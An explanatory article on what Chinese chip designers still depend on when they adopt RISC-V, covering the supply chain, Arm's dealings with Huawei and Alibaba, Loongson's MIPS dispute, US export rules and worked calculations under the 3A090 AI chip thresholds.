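# What Chinese chipmakers still depend on when they use the open RISC-V instruction set

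## What does a free instruction set give a chip designer, and what does it leave out?

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an instruction set, a published list of the commands that software may give a processor and what each command must do. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2010, and RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit association, now maintains it. Anyone may build a processor around it without a licence or a royalty. Companies own the two instruction sets that dominate ordinary computing. Intel and AMD control x86, the usual choice for PCs and servers, and the British company Arm controls the one in nearly every phone.

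Chinese chip designers took up RISC-V partly because nobody can withhold it. Arm, which owns its designs, has withheld licences for some of the fastest. But RISC-V doesn't include a processor design, the many other circuits a chip needs, the software to lay them all out or a factory to make the chip.

### One instruction, two processors

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in small storage slots called registers, and the basic 32-bit version of RISC-V has 32 of them. The command `addi x5, x6, 1` ("add immediate") takes the number in register 6, adds 1 and leaves the result in register 5. In memory the command is a string of 32 ones and zeros, which splits into five fields:

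| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 000000000001 | the constant to add, here 1 |
| 00110 | the register to read, here 6 |
| 000 | with the last field, the code for "add immediate" |
| 00101 | the register to write, here 5 |
| 0010011 | the group of commands to which addi belongs |

The codes come from the *RISC-V Instruction Set Summary*. The constant has 12 bits, and the first carries the sign, so a single addi can add any whole number from −2,048 to 2,047. RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*, the chapter that defines the basic set, puts the register fields in the same position in every format, which simplifies the circuit that decodes instructions.

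That is nearly all the specification needs to define about addi. It leaves open how the circuit does the addition, how long it takes and what else the processor does in the meantime.

Suppose the command just before our addi fetches a number from main memory into register 7, which on a fast processor can take a hundred clock ticks or more. The simplest kind of processor does one thing at a time, so it waits for the number to arrive before adding 1 to register 6. A server processor's circuits look ahead, detect that the addition does not need register 7, and carry it out at once. They hold the result until the fetch has finished, then make both results final in the program's original order. Both processors give the program the same answer, but the server processor does far more work per second and needs much more circuitry to do so, including spare registers, queues of waiting commands, and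 logic that tracks which command depends on which.

Engineers call this internal design the microarchitecture. A core is a complete processor design, with a microarchitecture detailed enough to place in a chip. Cores that share an instruction set can differ enormously in speed, and most of the hard engineering goes into the core. RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the specification lists avoiding a preference for any particular style of microarchitecture as a goal. Even the basic set of 40 instructions leaves designers some room, because RISC-V International allows a very simple chip to merge two of them and treat a third as "do nothing", which brings the count down to 38.

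The designer gets permission to build a core, a stable specification to follow, and the compilers and operating systems that other people have already adapted to that specification. RISC-V International says interest in RISC-V comes from having a common standard to which everyone can port software, not from the technology itself.

### From specification to packaged chip

A company that wants to make a RISC-V server processor can download the specification, but it still needs a core. Its engineers can write one in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits, or the company can license a finished core or use an open-source one. The processor also needs controllers for memory and for links to other chips, as well as PHYs, the partly analogue circuits at the chip's edge that send and receive electrical signals. Designers usually license many of these as ready-made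 circuit designs, called IP blocks.

Next, the designer uses electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the written description into logic gates, place them, route the wires and check that signals will arrive on time. EDA software needs process files from the foundry, the company that will make the chip. These files describe how transistors behave in a particular manufacturing process and how close together the wires may run. A layout made for one foundry's process needs a great deal of redesign to work in another's. The foundry then makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit, layer by layer, on silicon wafers. Finally, a packaging firm cuts up the wafers, tests the pieces and mounts them. For an AI processor, this step often includes joining the chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package.

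| Step | Usual supplier | Does RISC-V make it free? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Intel or Arm under licence, RISC-V International, or the chip company itself | Yes |
| Core | An in-house team, a vendor such as SiFive (US) or Andes (Taiwan), or an open-source project | Only where someone chooses to publish a core |
| Other IP blocks | Specialist vendors, among them Synopsys and Cadence (US), or an in-house team | No |
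| EDA | Mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | No |
| Process files | The foundry, normally under a confidentiality agreement | No |
| Manufacture | Foundries such as TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) and SMIC (China) | No |
| Packaging and test | The foundry, or specialists such as ASE (Taiwan) and JCET (China) | No |

RISC-V International warns designers in its guidance that they will need further intellectual property from elsewhere, possibly for a fee. The suppliers may also be harder to keep track of. *GenAI-Driven Approach to RISC-V Supply Chain Exploration* (Petrovic, Schamschurko and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain for RISC-V car chips as more scattered than those for proprietary instruction sets, with separate firms for cores, design tools, manufacture and packaging.

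The first row of the table also matters less for AI chips than for general-purpose processors. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies such as Nvidia and AMD typically use their own instruction sets for specialised AI processors. The firms that license from Intel or Arm are usually makers of general-purpose processors. A Chinese company designing an AI accelerator could always have written its own instruction set, though it would then have had to build the software for it.

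### What "open" covers

People often speak of RISC-V as "open-source hardware", and this runs together three different things.

RISC-V International compares its open specification to a dictionary, which defines words but cannot run a program, and rejects the popular comparison with Linux, which is working software. The association keeps a little control through the RISC-V trademark, which only members may use, and only on designs that comply with the specification, but a company can do without the logo.

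An open-source core is a design that its developer gives away. Berkeley researchers have published several RISC-V cores that anyone can download and build on, but a company may keep its own core entirely secret. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reassures American firms that they can help write the standard without sharing the sensitive know-how in their designs. Since other firms can keep their designs secret, a Chinese firm does not get anyone's best core just by adopting RISC-V.

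A fully open route to silicon would require free design tools and process files as well, so that a person could go from idea to finished layout without signing any agreements. Such a route exists only for older manufacturing processes. In 2020 the American foundry SkyWater and Google published process files for a 130-nanometre process, which was new around 2001. Leading AI chips use processes of 5 nanometres and below, and foundries closely guard the files for those. Even with open files, designers still need someone with a factory to make their chips.

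### From Berkeley to Switzerland

Krste Asanović, a Berkeley professor, and the graduate students Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman began RISC-V in May 2010. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, they worked in a parallel-computing laboratory to which Intel and Microsoft gave $10 million over five years, and the sponsors had not asked for an instruction set. RISC stands for "reduced instruction set computer", an approach that favours simple commands, and the V marks the fifth such project at Berkeley. The group published its first manual in May 2011. It filed no patents because it believed the instruction set contained only ideas that go back at least 40 years, though the internal design of a processor can still be patented. The group relied on STMicroelectronics to make the first RISC-V chip in 2011, on a 28-nanometre process, and the company donated the manufacturing.

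In 2015, 36 founding members launched the RISC-V Foundation in the United States. By late 2019 it was preparing to leave the country, and its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world were worried about "possible geopolitical disruption" and would feel more comfortable if the foundation were not American. It reincorporated in Switzerland in March 2020 as RISC-V International.

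RISC-V International denies that any one country, company, government or event prompted the move, but CSIS attributes it to a wish to avoid breaching US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. The dates suggest a mix of motives. The foundation first mentioned its intention in December 2018, five months before the US restricted exports to Huawei, so the restrictions cannot have started the plan, though they probably added to members' concerns.

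### The US export rules in outline

Most of the American controls that matter for chips are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The basic question is whether an item, which may be a physical good, software or technical information, is "subject to the EAR".

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it now is, as subject to the regulations (EAR). The EAR also cover certain foreign goods made with American technology, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content. For goods going to China, that usually means more than 25% of the value, though for some items any amount counts. Whether an exporter needs a licence for something subject to the EAR depends on what it is, where it is going, who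 will receive it and what they will do with it. Many ordinary goods don't need one.

**Published information** falls outside the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers unclassified technology and software made available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce firearms. The RISC-V specification plainly qualifies, and the design files of an open-source core generally do too. A secret core that an American vendor licenses to its customers does not qualify, even though it runs the same instructions. The exclusion also does not cover finished chips, because it applies only to information and software.

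The Swiss move changed less than its publicity suggested. The EAR already did not cover the published specification when the foundation was American, and RISC-V International says the move did not get around any existing restriction. It did give more certainty about the future, especially about who may help write later versions. CSET judges that BIS's one clear remaining option is to restrict participation by American firms. But a BIS exclusion for standards work lets companies release less sensitive technology, provided that the resulting standard is public or meant to become so. CSET traces that exclusion to 2019, when the controls on Huawei drove American firms out of telecoms standards bodies and BIS had to repair the damage.

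**The Entity List** names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. BIS began it in 1997 to keep goods away from weapons programmes and later widened the grounds to national security and foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on it. For many firms the entry reads "all items subject to the EAR", which, according to BIS's *Entity List* page, covers even ordinary goods that other buyers in the same country could get without a licence. A listed company can still download the RISC-V specification, because published information is not subject to the EAR. Its access to American design software is at much greater risk. BIS treats a software licence key like the software it unlocks, so if a company renews its tools every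 year, the vendor may need an export licence to send the next key once the company is listed.

It is unsettled how far a listing reaches within a corporate group. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, but it suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027.

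The foreign direct product rule has the broadest reach. If a Shanghai company designs a RISC-V chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it on machines that embody American technology, the chip can be subject to the EAR even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The rule can apply when a "major component" of the foundry's plant is itself the product of specified US technology or software. BIS counts any equipment essential to production as a major component, including test equipment.

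Whether the chip is actually covered depends on a further test, which differs between versions of the BIS rule. One version, based on a licence requirement BIS added in August 2020, applies when a company with a particular Entity List footnote, such as Huawei, is a party to the deal or will use the item in its own products. Another applies to advanced AI chips, which BIS defines mainly by computing performance, whatever country they are going to. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised its AI chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same revision, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves foreign foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a Chinese designer is not a controlled AI chip. Using a free instruction set therefore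 does not take the Shanghai company's finished chip out of American jurisdiction.

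## Which foreign controls does RISC-V remove?

Nobody can refuse a company permission to build a processor that runs RISC-V. Designers who use Arm, x86 or MIPS (an older American instruction set once common in routers) need permission from the instruction set's owner. The owner can charge for it, attach conditions, sue over those conditions, or stop cooperating when a government tells it to.

### What a licence gives its owner

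Arm sells two main kinds of licence. An architecture licence allows a company to design its own cores around Arm's instruction set. A core licence supplies a finished processor design, which the customer combines with memory, radios and other circuits, according to *Huawei*, a BBC report on Arm's dealings with that company. Under both licences, the customer usually pays Arm a royalty on each chip and has to return to Arm for the next version. x86 is harder to obtain. CSET notes that even AMD makes its x86 processors under a licence from Intel.

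Arm's dispute with the American chipmaker Qualcomm shows how much the owner of an instruction set can demand. In 2021 Qualcomm paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up with an Arm licence and a promising processor design. Arm sued to make Qualcomm either destroy the designs or negotiate new terms, probably with a higher royalty, according to Clarke (2024), in *Arm loses out in Qualcomm court case, wants a re-trial*. In December 2024 a Delaware jury found that Qualcomm had a proper licence for its processors, but could not agree on whether Nuvia had broken its own agreement. PC makers had invested heavily in laptops built around the chips, and DIGITIMES reported that a defeat for Qualcomm could have halted shipments.

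A government can gain leverage over a processor designer through its owner. Export law treats a processor design as technology, and where that technology originated can matter more than where its seller is based. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020, Wendy Wysong of the law firm Steptoe told the *Financial Times* that more American staff, money and technology could eventually bring Arm under US sanctions. The sale later fell through, but Arm had already learned in 2019 how far US law might apply to a British company.

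### Arm and Huawei, 2019

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Arm is based in Cambridge, England, and at the time belonged to the Japanese group SoftBank. It nevertheless told its staff on 16 May to suspend business with Huawei and its subsidiaries, including active contracts, support and pending work. According to memos obtained by the BBC, Arm did this because its designs contained "US origin technology".

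Arm's engineers could no longer send code or updates to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, or discuss technical matters with it. If Huawei employees raised business at an industry event, Arm staff were to politely decline to discuss it, and Arm warned them in the memo that they could be personally liable for a breach. The ban appeared to extend to Arm China, a joint venture in which Arm held 49%. The US government granted a 90-day reprieve from some of the restrictions, but Arm believed the reprieve did not cover its work.

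Huawei could keep making the chips it had already designed, but the next generation was a problem. A source at Arm told the BBC that the upcoming Kirin 985 phone processor would probably be unaffected, but that Huawei would probably have to rebuild that chip's successor from scratch. Huawei's server processors and the main chip in its 5G base stations also used Arm technology.

Arm reversed course about five months later. After what it called a comprehensive review, it decided that its current architecture, ARMv8-A, and the next one were "of non-US origin", according to The Register's *Arm says it can flog chip blueprints to Chinese giant* (2019). South China Morning Post's *UK chip software company ARM says it will keep working* reported that Arm acknowledged some of its other products originated in the United States. When the next architecture, v9, came out in 2021, an Arm spokeswoman told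 the South China Morning Post that HiSilicon could license it, though she did not know whether Huawei had tried to.

Huawei's contract also gave it some protection. Klaehne (2019), in *ARM Officially Announces It Will Continue to Supply Huawei and HiSilicon*, describes Huawei's ARMv8 licence as perpetual. Huawei could presumably have kept designing ARMv8 cores during a longer suspension, but without Arm's support or access to the later architecture.

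The BBC could not establish whether the US Commerce Department had advised Arm to suspend business with Huawei or whether Arm was acting on its own reading of the rules. Arm decided to resume after its own review, which it then reported to the American authorities. Huawei's access therefore depended on how Arm's lawyers interpreted US regulations. A company that designs its own RISC-V core has no such supplier for the instruction set, so it avoids this risk.

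### Arm and Alibaba, 2022

In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its Neoverse V cores, its fastest designs for data centres, to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would refuse export licences because the cores performed too well, according to Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022). The *Financial Times*' sources linked the refusal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The restriction affected the new V2 core and its predecessor, V1. It was the first time Arm was known to have decided that it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

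No government had formally turned Alibaba down. Engadget's *ARM won't sell its latest chip designs in China* reports that Arm could have applied for a licence but expected to fail. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, though Arm's reply is consistent with it. Arm said it complied with the latest controls and had a process for supplying Chinese partners with "optimized solutions" that met their performance needs.

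RISC-V would have helped Alibaba less than Huawei. Huawei's trouble began with its placement on the US Entity List, whereas Alibaba wanted to buy a finished core and the obstacle was the core's speed. With RISC-V, Alibaba may design a core as fast as Neoverse V2 without Arm's permission, but it has to do the engineering it had hoped to buy. It could look for a foreign supplier of fast RISC-V cores, but a core that matched V2 would probably run into the same export limits on performance.

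### Loongson and MIPS

The Chinese processor company Loongson built its business on MIPS, an American instruction set. Its predecessor, a state research institute, had worked on MIPS processors since the 2000s. *Loongson Licenses MIPS32 and MIPS64 Architectures for Embedded and Computing Applications* (MIPS Technologies, 2011) announced a licence for Loongson to continue developing its own cores. In 2019 a Shanghai company, CIP United, acquired exclusive rights to license MIPS in China. Loongson moved to its own instruction set, LoongArch, in 2020, and Loongson and CIP United were soon in arbitration.

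CIP United made seven claims, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker Loongson wins case over rights to MIPS architecture* summarises as unlicensed MIPS processors, misuse of confidential information and unpaid royalties. It also demanded an audit. CIP United says that more than 80% of Loongson's revenue from 2018 to 2021 came from MIPS-based products, and it cites an analysis by a Shanghai intellectual-property exchange that found the virtualisation part of LoongArch "highly similar" to MIPS. Virtualisation lets one processor run several operating systems as though each had its own machine.

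Loongson won most of its dispute with CIP United over the MIPS rights. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that Loongson's 3A5000 processor did not infringe them, according to Caixin's *Chip Designer Loongson Fends Off Lawsuit Over Its First Self-Developed CPU* (2023). A few months later, arbitrators in Hong Kong rejected six of the seven claims but ordered Loongson to pay 23.2 million yuan ($3.21 million) in royalties, according to Caixin's *Loongson Must Pay CIP $3.21 Million in Royalties* (2023). In the final award, the arbitrators ordered CIP United to pay Loongson 41 million yuan towards the cost of the case, about 18 million yuan more than Loongson owed in royalties, before any late-payment charges. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that politics influenced the outcome but offers no direct evidence, and both companies are Chinese.

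The MIPS dispute is weak evidence about export controls because it was commercial and they played no part in it. The United States put Loongson on the Entity List separately, in March 2023. The dispute does show that a licensee cannot choose who will hold the rights in future, and that giving up an instruction set may not end a dispute over it. RISC-V has no royalties to audit and no exclusive licence that an owner could sell to a rival, but a patent holder could still bring a claim over a processor's internal design.

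Loongson chose to design its own instruction set rather than adopt RISC-V. According to an article on the site of RISC-V International, the company reasoned that foreign owners control everything built around an instruction set by requiring authorisation to use it. Loongson compared Chinese designers to novelists writing in English, who may produce good books but cannot found a national literature that way. Having its own instruction set gives Loongson more control than RISC-V would, but the company cannot share the work of adapting software with RISC-V users elsewhere.

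A designer who leaves Arm for RISC-V also has less mature software to work with, because developers have spent years writing and tuning programs for Arm phones and servers. There are fewer ready-made high-performance cores to buy, too.

Many Chinese companies have accepted these drawbacks for at least some products. *China bets on open-source RISC-V for chip design* (Che, 2022) reported that they wanted to save licence fees and limit the damage if US sanctions cut them off. The market research firm Frost & Sullivan puts China's market for RISC-V main control chips at 37.7 billion yuan in 2025, up from 1.1 billion in 2021, according to China Daily's *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026). Those sales show wide adoption but little about how well RISC-V replaces Arm's best cores, because such a total counts low-cost controllers for household appliances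 and server processors alike.

### Which RISC-V work remains under American control

The published RISC-V specification falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Mark Warner (2025), a Democratic senator from Virginia who wants tighter controls, acknowledged in a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the agency has historically treated the regulations as "inapplicable to most open source technologies".

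The exclusion depends on how someone shares the information. If an engineer at a Californian company drafts a new RISC-V instruction for multiplying matrices and posts it on a public website, she needs no export licence, even though anyone in Shenzhen can read it. Talks at conferences open to the interested public and documents in public libraries also count as publication, according to the regulation's text on eCFR. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a compliance page from a physics laboratory in California, says the rule also covers submitting a manuscript if the author intends the material to become public on acceptance.

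Suppose her company has a circuit that carries out the new instruction unusually fast, and keeps the design secret. If she emails that design to a Chinese customer, she exports technology subject to the EAR. She will usually need a licence if the customer is on the Entity List. Otherwise, whether she needs one depends mainly on how BIS classifies the design.

The American company SiFive sells finished RISC-V cores. Kevin Krewell, an analyst at TIRIAS Research, told The China Project (*U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech*) that Washington could stop SiFive from licensing high-performance cores to China but could not keep Chinese companies from using the instruction set. SiFive owns any custom extensions it creates and does not have to publish them.

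Technical help can be an export even if no file changes hands. An engineer who explains an unpublished design over the telephone has released technology. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese national working in its California office, BIS generally also treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

BIS can also restrict what Americans do, even when they share nothing subject to the EAR. In October 2022, it used this power to restrict Americans who service advanced chipmaking equipment in China, but it has not applied it to RISC-V design. Standards groups may discuss material that is not yet public, and American companies can often rely on BIS's exclusion for standards work to share it.

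### Proposals to restrict RISC-V

In October 2023, several members of Congress called for controls on American work with China on RISC-V. Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner wanted to limit this work, and Representative Mike Gallagher proposed requiring Americans and American companies to get an export licence for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Lawmakers Want to Block China from 'American' RISC-V*. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance in chip-design intellectual property.

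A larger group followed on 1 November with a letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Rubio, Select Committee Members Urge Sec. Raimondo* (2023) names Gallagher, Rubio and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi as the group's leaders. Eighteen people signed the letter, including five Democrats, according to a Reuters report in The Hindu.

The letter from the Select Committee on the CCP (2023) proposed using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require any American to get a licence before engaging with China on RISC-V "or other instruction set architecture". The lawmakers argued that Chinese membership of the RISC-V association had grown sharply since 2018, as the US tightened its controls, and that China reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. They also pointed to Biren, an AI chip company on the Entity List that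 was reportedly working with RISC-V, and to a new Chinese industry committee whose members included organisations on that list. They wanted the United States and its allies to keep collaborating openly while "ensuring the PRC is unable to benefit".

In *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, the lawyer Mitchell argues that lawmakers who want to restrict RISC-V may understand open technology perfectly well, though Mitchell does not endorse their conclusion. Open publication makes a field advance faster, but it also narrows the gap between the leader and everyone else. In a calm period, a government will usually prefer the faster advance. If it expects a military confrontation, it may accept slower progress to keep its lead. Mitchell thinks the lawmakers singled out RISC-V because Congress could not remove the open-source exclusion altogether without doing too much damage to the American software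 industry.

CSET thinks that limiting American participation in standards work is the only regulatory tool that might slow China's adoption of RISC-V. It doubts that the limits would have much effect, because the other members would continue without the Americans. The limits might also lead American start-ups to move abroad or incorporate there from the start, and larger companies to return to proprietary instruction sets that suit them less well. CSET suggests that the US government support American participation instead, partly so that China does not steer the standard alone.

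ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, disputes that standards meetings leak valuable know-how. Its analyst Nigel Cory argued that participants usually discuss what the technology should do without disclosing confidential information about how to build it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* (2024). Cory also warned that American companies might end up with a US-only version of RISC-V and then have to design already expensive chips to two standards.

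Some opponents of restricting RISC-V have a stake in the result. A SiFive executive likened restrictions to telling people that they could not work on the internet, but SiFive sells RISC-V cores and would lose Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*, Calista Redmond of RISC-V International replied to the lawmakers that no single company or country controls the standard. Ron Oleynik, an export lawyer at Holland & Knight, told The China Project that controls on an open, royalty-free technology would go against the whole American system of export controls. He said Washington could instead use sanctions, which forbid transactions with particular people or companies and so do not require it to classify the technology.

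The effect of restricting American participation depends largely on what Chinese companies gain from that participation. They already have the ratified specification, and no American rule can change that. A restriction might still slow them if later versions rely heavily on American engineers. The 2023 letter asserts that China gets access to American expertise through the association, but it does not identify any sensitive design or technique that China obtained this way. On the available evidence, a ban on standards work would have an uncertain effect on China and would more predictably harm American companies.

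### What the Commerce Department did

In April 2024 the department told the lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks and considering whether to act under its existing powers, but would have to be careful not to harm American companies in international RISC-V groups, according to South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*. Three months later BIS issued a new rule on standards work. BIS said the rule addressed some of American industry's complaints that uncertainty over export controls was keeping companies out of international standards bodies. The rule made participation easier, which was roughly the opposite of what the lawmakers had asked for.

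Warner tried again in September 2025, under a new administration. He told BIS that Chinese companies now held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, including Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, both on the Entity List. He asked the agency to consider using its deemed-export powers where American companies contribute to projects that listed firms help to govern, and to issue guidance on taking part in such organisations. But the deemed-export rule applies only to technology subject to the EAR, so BIS would have to narrow the exclusion for published information before it could apply the rule to contributions that companies make in public.

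BIS appears to have taken no public action against RISC-V since then and to have published no conclusion from the 2024 review. It has focused on AI chips and access to them. John Moolenaar, who signed the 2023 letter and now chairs the House committee, welcomed the November 2026 rule on remote access for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". His statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), concerns who may use advanced American chips and does not mention instruction sets.

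## Do the export rules on AI chips depend on the instruction set?

No. BIS controls advanced AI chips under EAR category 3A090, which depends mainly on how much arithmetic a chip can do and how much silicon it uses. The text of 3A090 on eCFR never mentions instruction sets, so an accelerator with RISC-V cores faces the same test as one with Arm cores.

### How BIS measures a chip

Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, called matrices. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. BIS measures a chip's capacity for this work as total processing performance (TPP):

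TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip can do per second, in trillions. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so you can get the TPP by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length. A chip that does 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The total covers every processing unit on the chip.

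BIS then divides by area:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes the area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which are raised, three-dimensional transistors that foundries generally use at 16 nanometres and below. Without a density test, a designer could split one powerful accelerator into several small ones, each with a modest TPP, and connect them on a circuit board.

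A processor falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The rules also depend on a chip's purpose. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so a chip for self-driving cars can be exempt while an equally fast server chip is controlled.

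The two paragraphs date from October 2023, when BIS replaced its original criteria, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The thresholds remain in force as of December 2026. BIS revised its AI chip rules in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster lists no change to the TPP or density limits.

TPP is a theoretical peak, based on the highest speed the manufacturer claims. A RISC-V accelerator can therefore have the same TPP as a rival with excellent software, even if its own immature software lets customers use only a third of its computing power.

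A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has no instruction set. It applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. A 110 mm² stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second is above that threshold, at about 7.3 gigabytes per second per mm². If HBM shares a package with a processor and the package's main function is processing, BIS assesses the package as a processor instead.

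### An accelerator with a TPP of 3,200

Suppose a Shanghai company designs an accelerator that does 400 TOPS on 8-bit numbers. It has a single logic die of 500 mm², which a Taiwanese foundry makes on a 7-nanometre process. The 400 TOPS correspond to 200 MacTOPS, so:

TPP = 2 × 200 × 8 = 3,200

performance density = 3,200 ÷ 500 = 6.4

The TPP is below 4,800, but it exceeds 1,600 and the density exceeds 5.92. The chip therefore belongs in 3A090.a if the company designs or markets it for data centres and no other bit length gives a higher TPP.

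The calculation also assumes that the 400 TOPS are "dense", meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and their makers advertise a higher "sparse" figure, often twice the dense one. BIS uses the dense figure. If the company's 400 TOPS were sparse and the dense figure were 200, the TPP would be 1,600 and the density 3.2. These are exactly the lower limits of 3A090.b, so the chip would still be controlled.

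Enlarging the die to 541 mm² would bring the chip's performance density below 5.92 and move it from 3A090.a to 3A090.b. This would help a little, because sellers of data-centre chips in 3A090.b can try an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which they tell BIS before shipping and BIS may still require a licence. To leave 3A090 altogether at the same speed, the chip would need more than 2,000 mm² of logic. Standard lithography machines can print a die of about 858 mm² at most, so the company would have to split the design across at least three dies. It would be simpler to cut performance by a little over half, which would bring the TPP below 1,600, but customers would then need more than twice as many chips for the same work.

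### Who can get a licence

A seller generally needs a licence to send a 3A090 processor to China. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial until January 2026, when it agreed to consider some of them case by case in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

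To qualify, the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that supplying China will not delay American orders. The number shipped to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test all or a sample of each shipment, and the Chinese customer must screen its own users. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

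The policy does not help the Shanghai company, because it applies only to exports from the United States. If the company's accelerator is subject to the EAR because the Taiwanese foundry used American technology, sending it from Taiwan to Shanghai still requires a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial. An American company can apply to sell China a chip with more than six times the TPP and have the application considered on its merits. This difference depends on where the shipment starts, so switching to RISC-V would not change it.

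The company also cannot avoid the control by installing the accelerators in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS already required a licence when the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. The November 2026 rule added a limit on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 3,750 accelerators like the one in the example. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that share work as a single system count together.

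### A 64-core RISC-V server processor

General-purpose processors usually come out very differently. Take a RISC-V server processor with 64 cores, each of which can do 32 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per clock tick, at 2.5 billion ticks per second:

64 × 32 × 2.5 billion = 5.12 trillion multiply-accumulates per second

TPP = 2 × 5.12 × 8 ≈ 82

This is about a twentieth of the lowest TPP limit in 3A090, so the die size makes no difference. The result assumes that 2.5 GHz is the highest speed the maker claims, that the chip has no separate AI unit, and that other bit lengths give no higher TPP. A core that does half as many multiplications on numbers twice as long has the same TPP.

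The processor belongs in a much less restrictive category, 3A991, unless it has special features such as radiation hardening or controlled encryption. Category 3A991 includes any microprocessor with a clock faster than 25 MHz, and this one runs at a hundred times that speed. Other chips qualify if they perform at least 8 TOPS, and this one performs 10.24.

BIS controls items under 3A991 for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves create a licence requirement for China, so an ordinary Chinese cloud company could buy the processor without a licence. Military users and companies on the Entity List face further restrictions. A foreign foundry may also have to presume that a Chinese-designed processor made on an advanced node falls under 3A090.a, despite its low total processing performance (TPP).

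### Replacing the control core

The accelerator in the first example probably contains a few ordinary processor cores, but they do very little of its arithmetic. A control core runs the program that schedules the work, issuing commands to fetch blocks of numbers from memory, multiply them and store the results. The multiplication takes place in matrix units, which are large grids of multipliers and adders. A single command can start thousands of multiplications. The accelerator's designer usually defines these commands itself, whatever instruction set the control core uses.

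At a clock speed of 1 GHz, 200 MacTOPS requires 200,000 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. One core of the server processor described above does 32 per cycle. Even though it runs faster than 1 GHz, its TPP would be only 1.28, or 0.04% of the accelerator's.

If the Shanghai company replaces an Arm control core with a RISC-V core of similar size and speed, the TPP and the die area hardly change, so the accelerator remains in 3A090.a. The company avoids Arm's licence and royalty on that core, but it depends as much as before on a foundry that can fit the matrix units and their local memory onto the die and keep their power use manageable.

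Some designers add matrix commands to RISC-V itself, so one program can run both the processor core and the matrix unit. BIS counts the multiplications either way. Suppose the maker of the server processor gives each of its 64 cores a matrix unit that does 1,024 eight-bit multiply-accumulates per tick. At 2.5 GHz, the matrix units alone have a TPP of about 2,621. If the logic dies total 800 mm², the density is about 3.3, and the processor falls under 3A090.b, again assuming the maker sells it for data centres.

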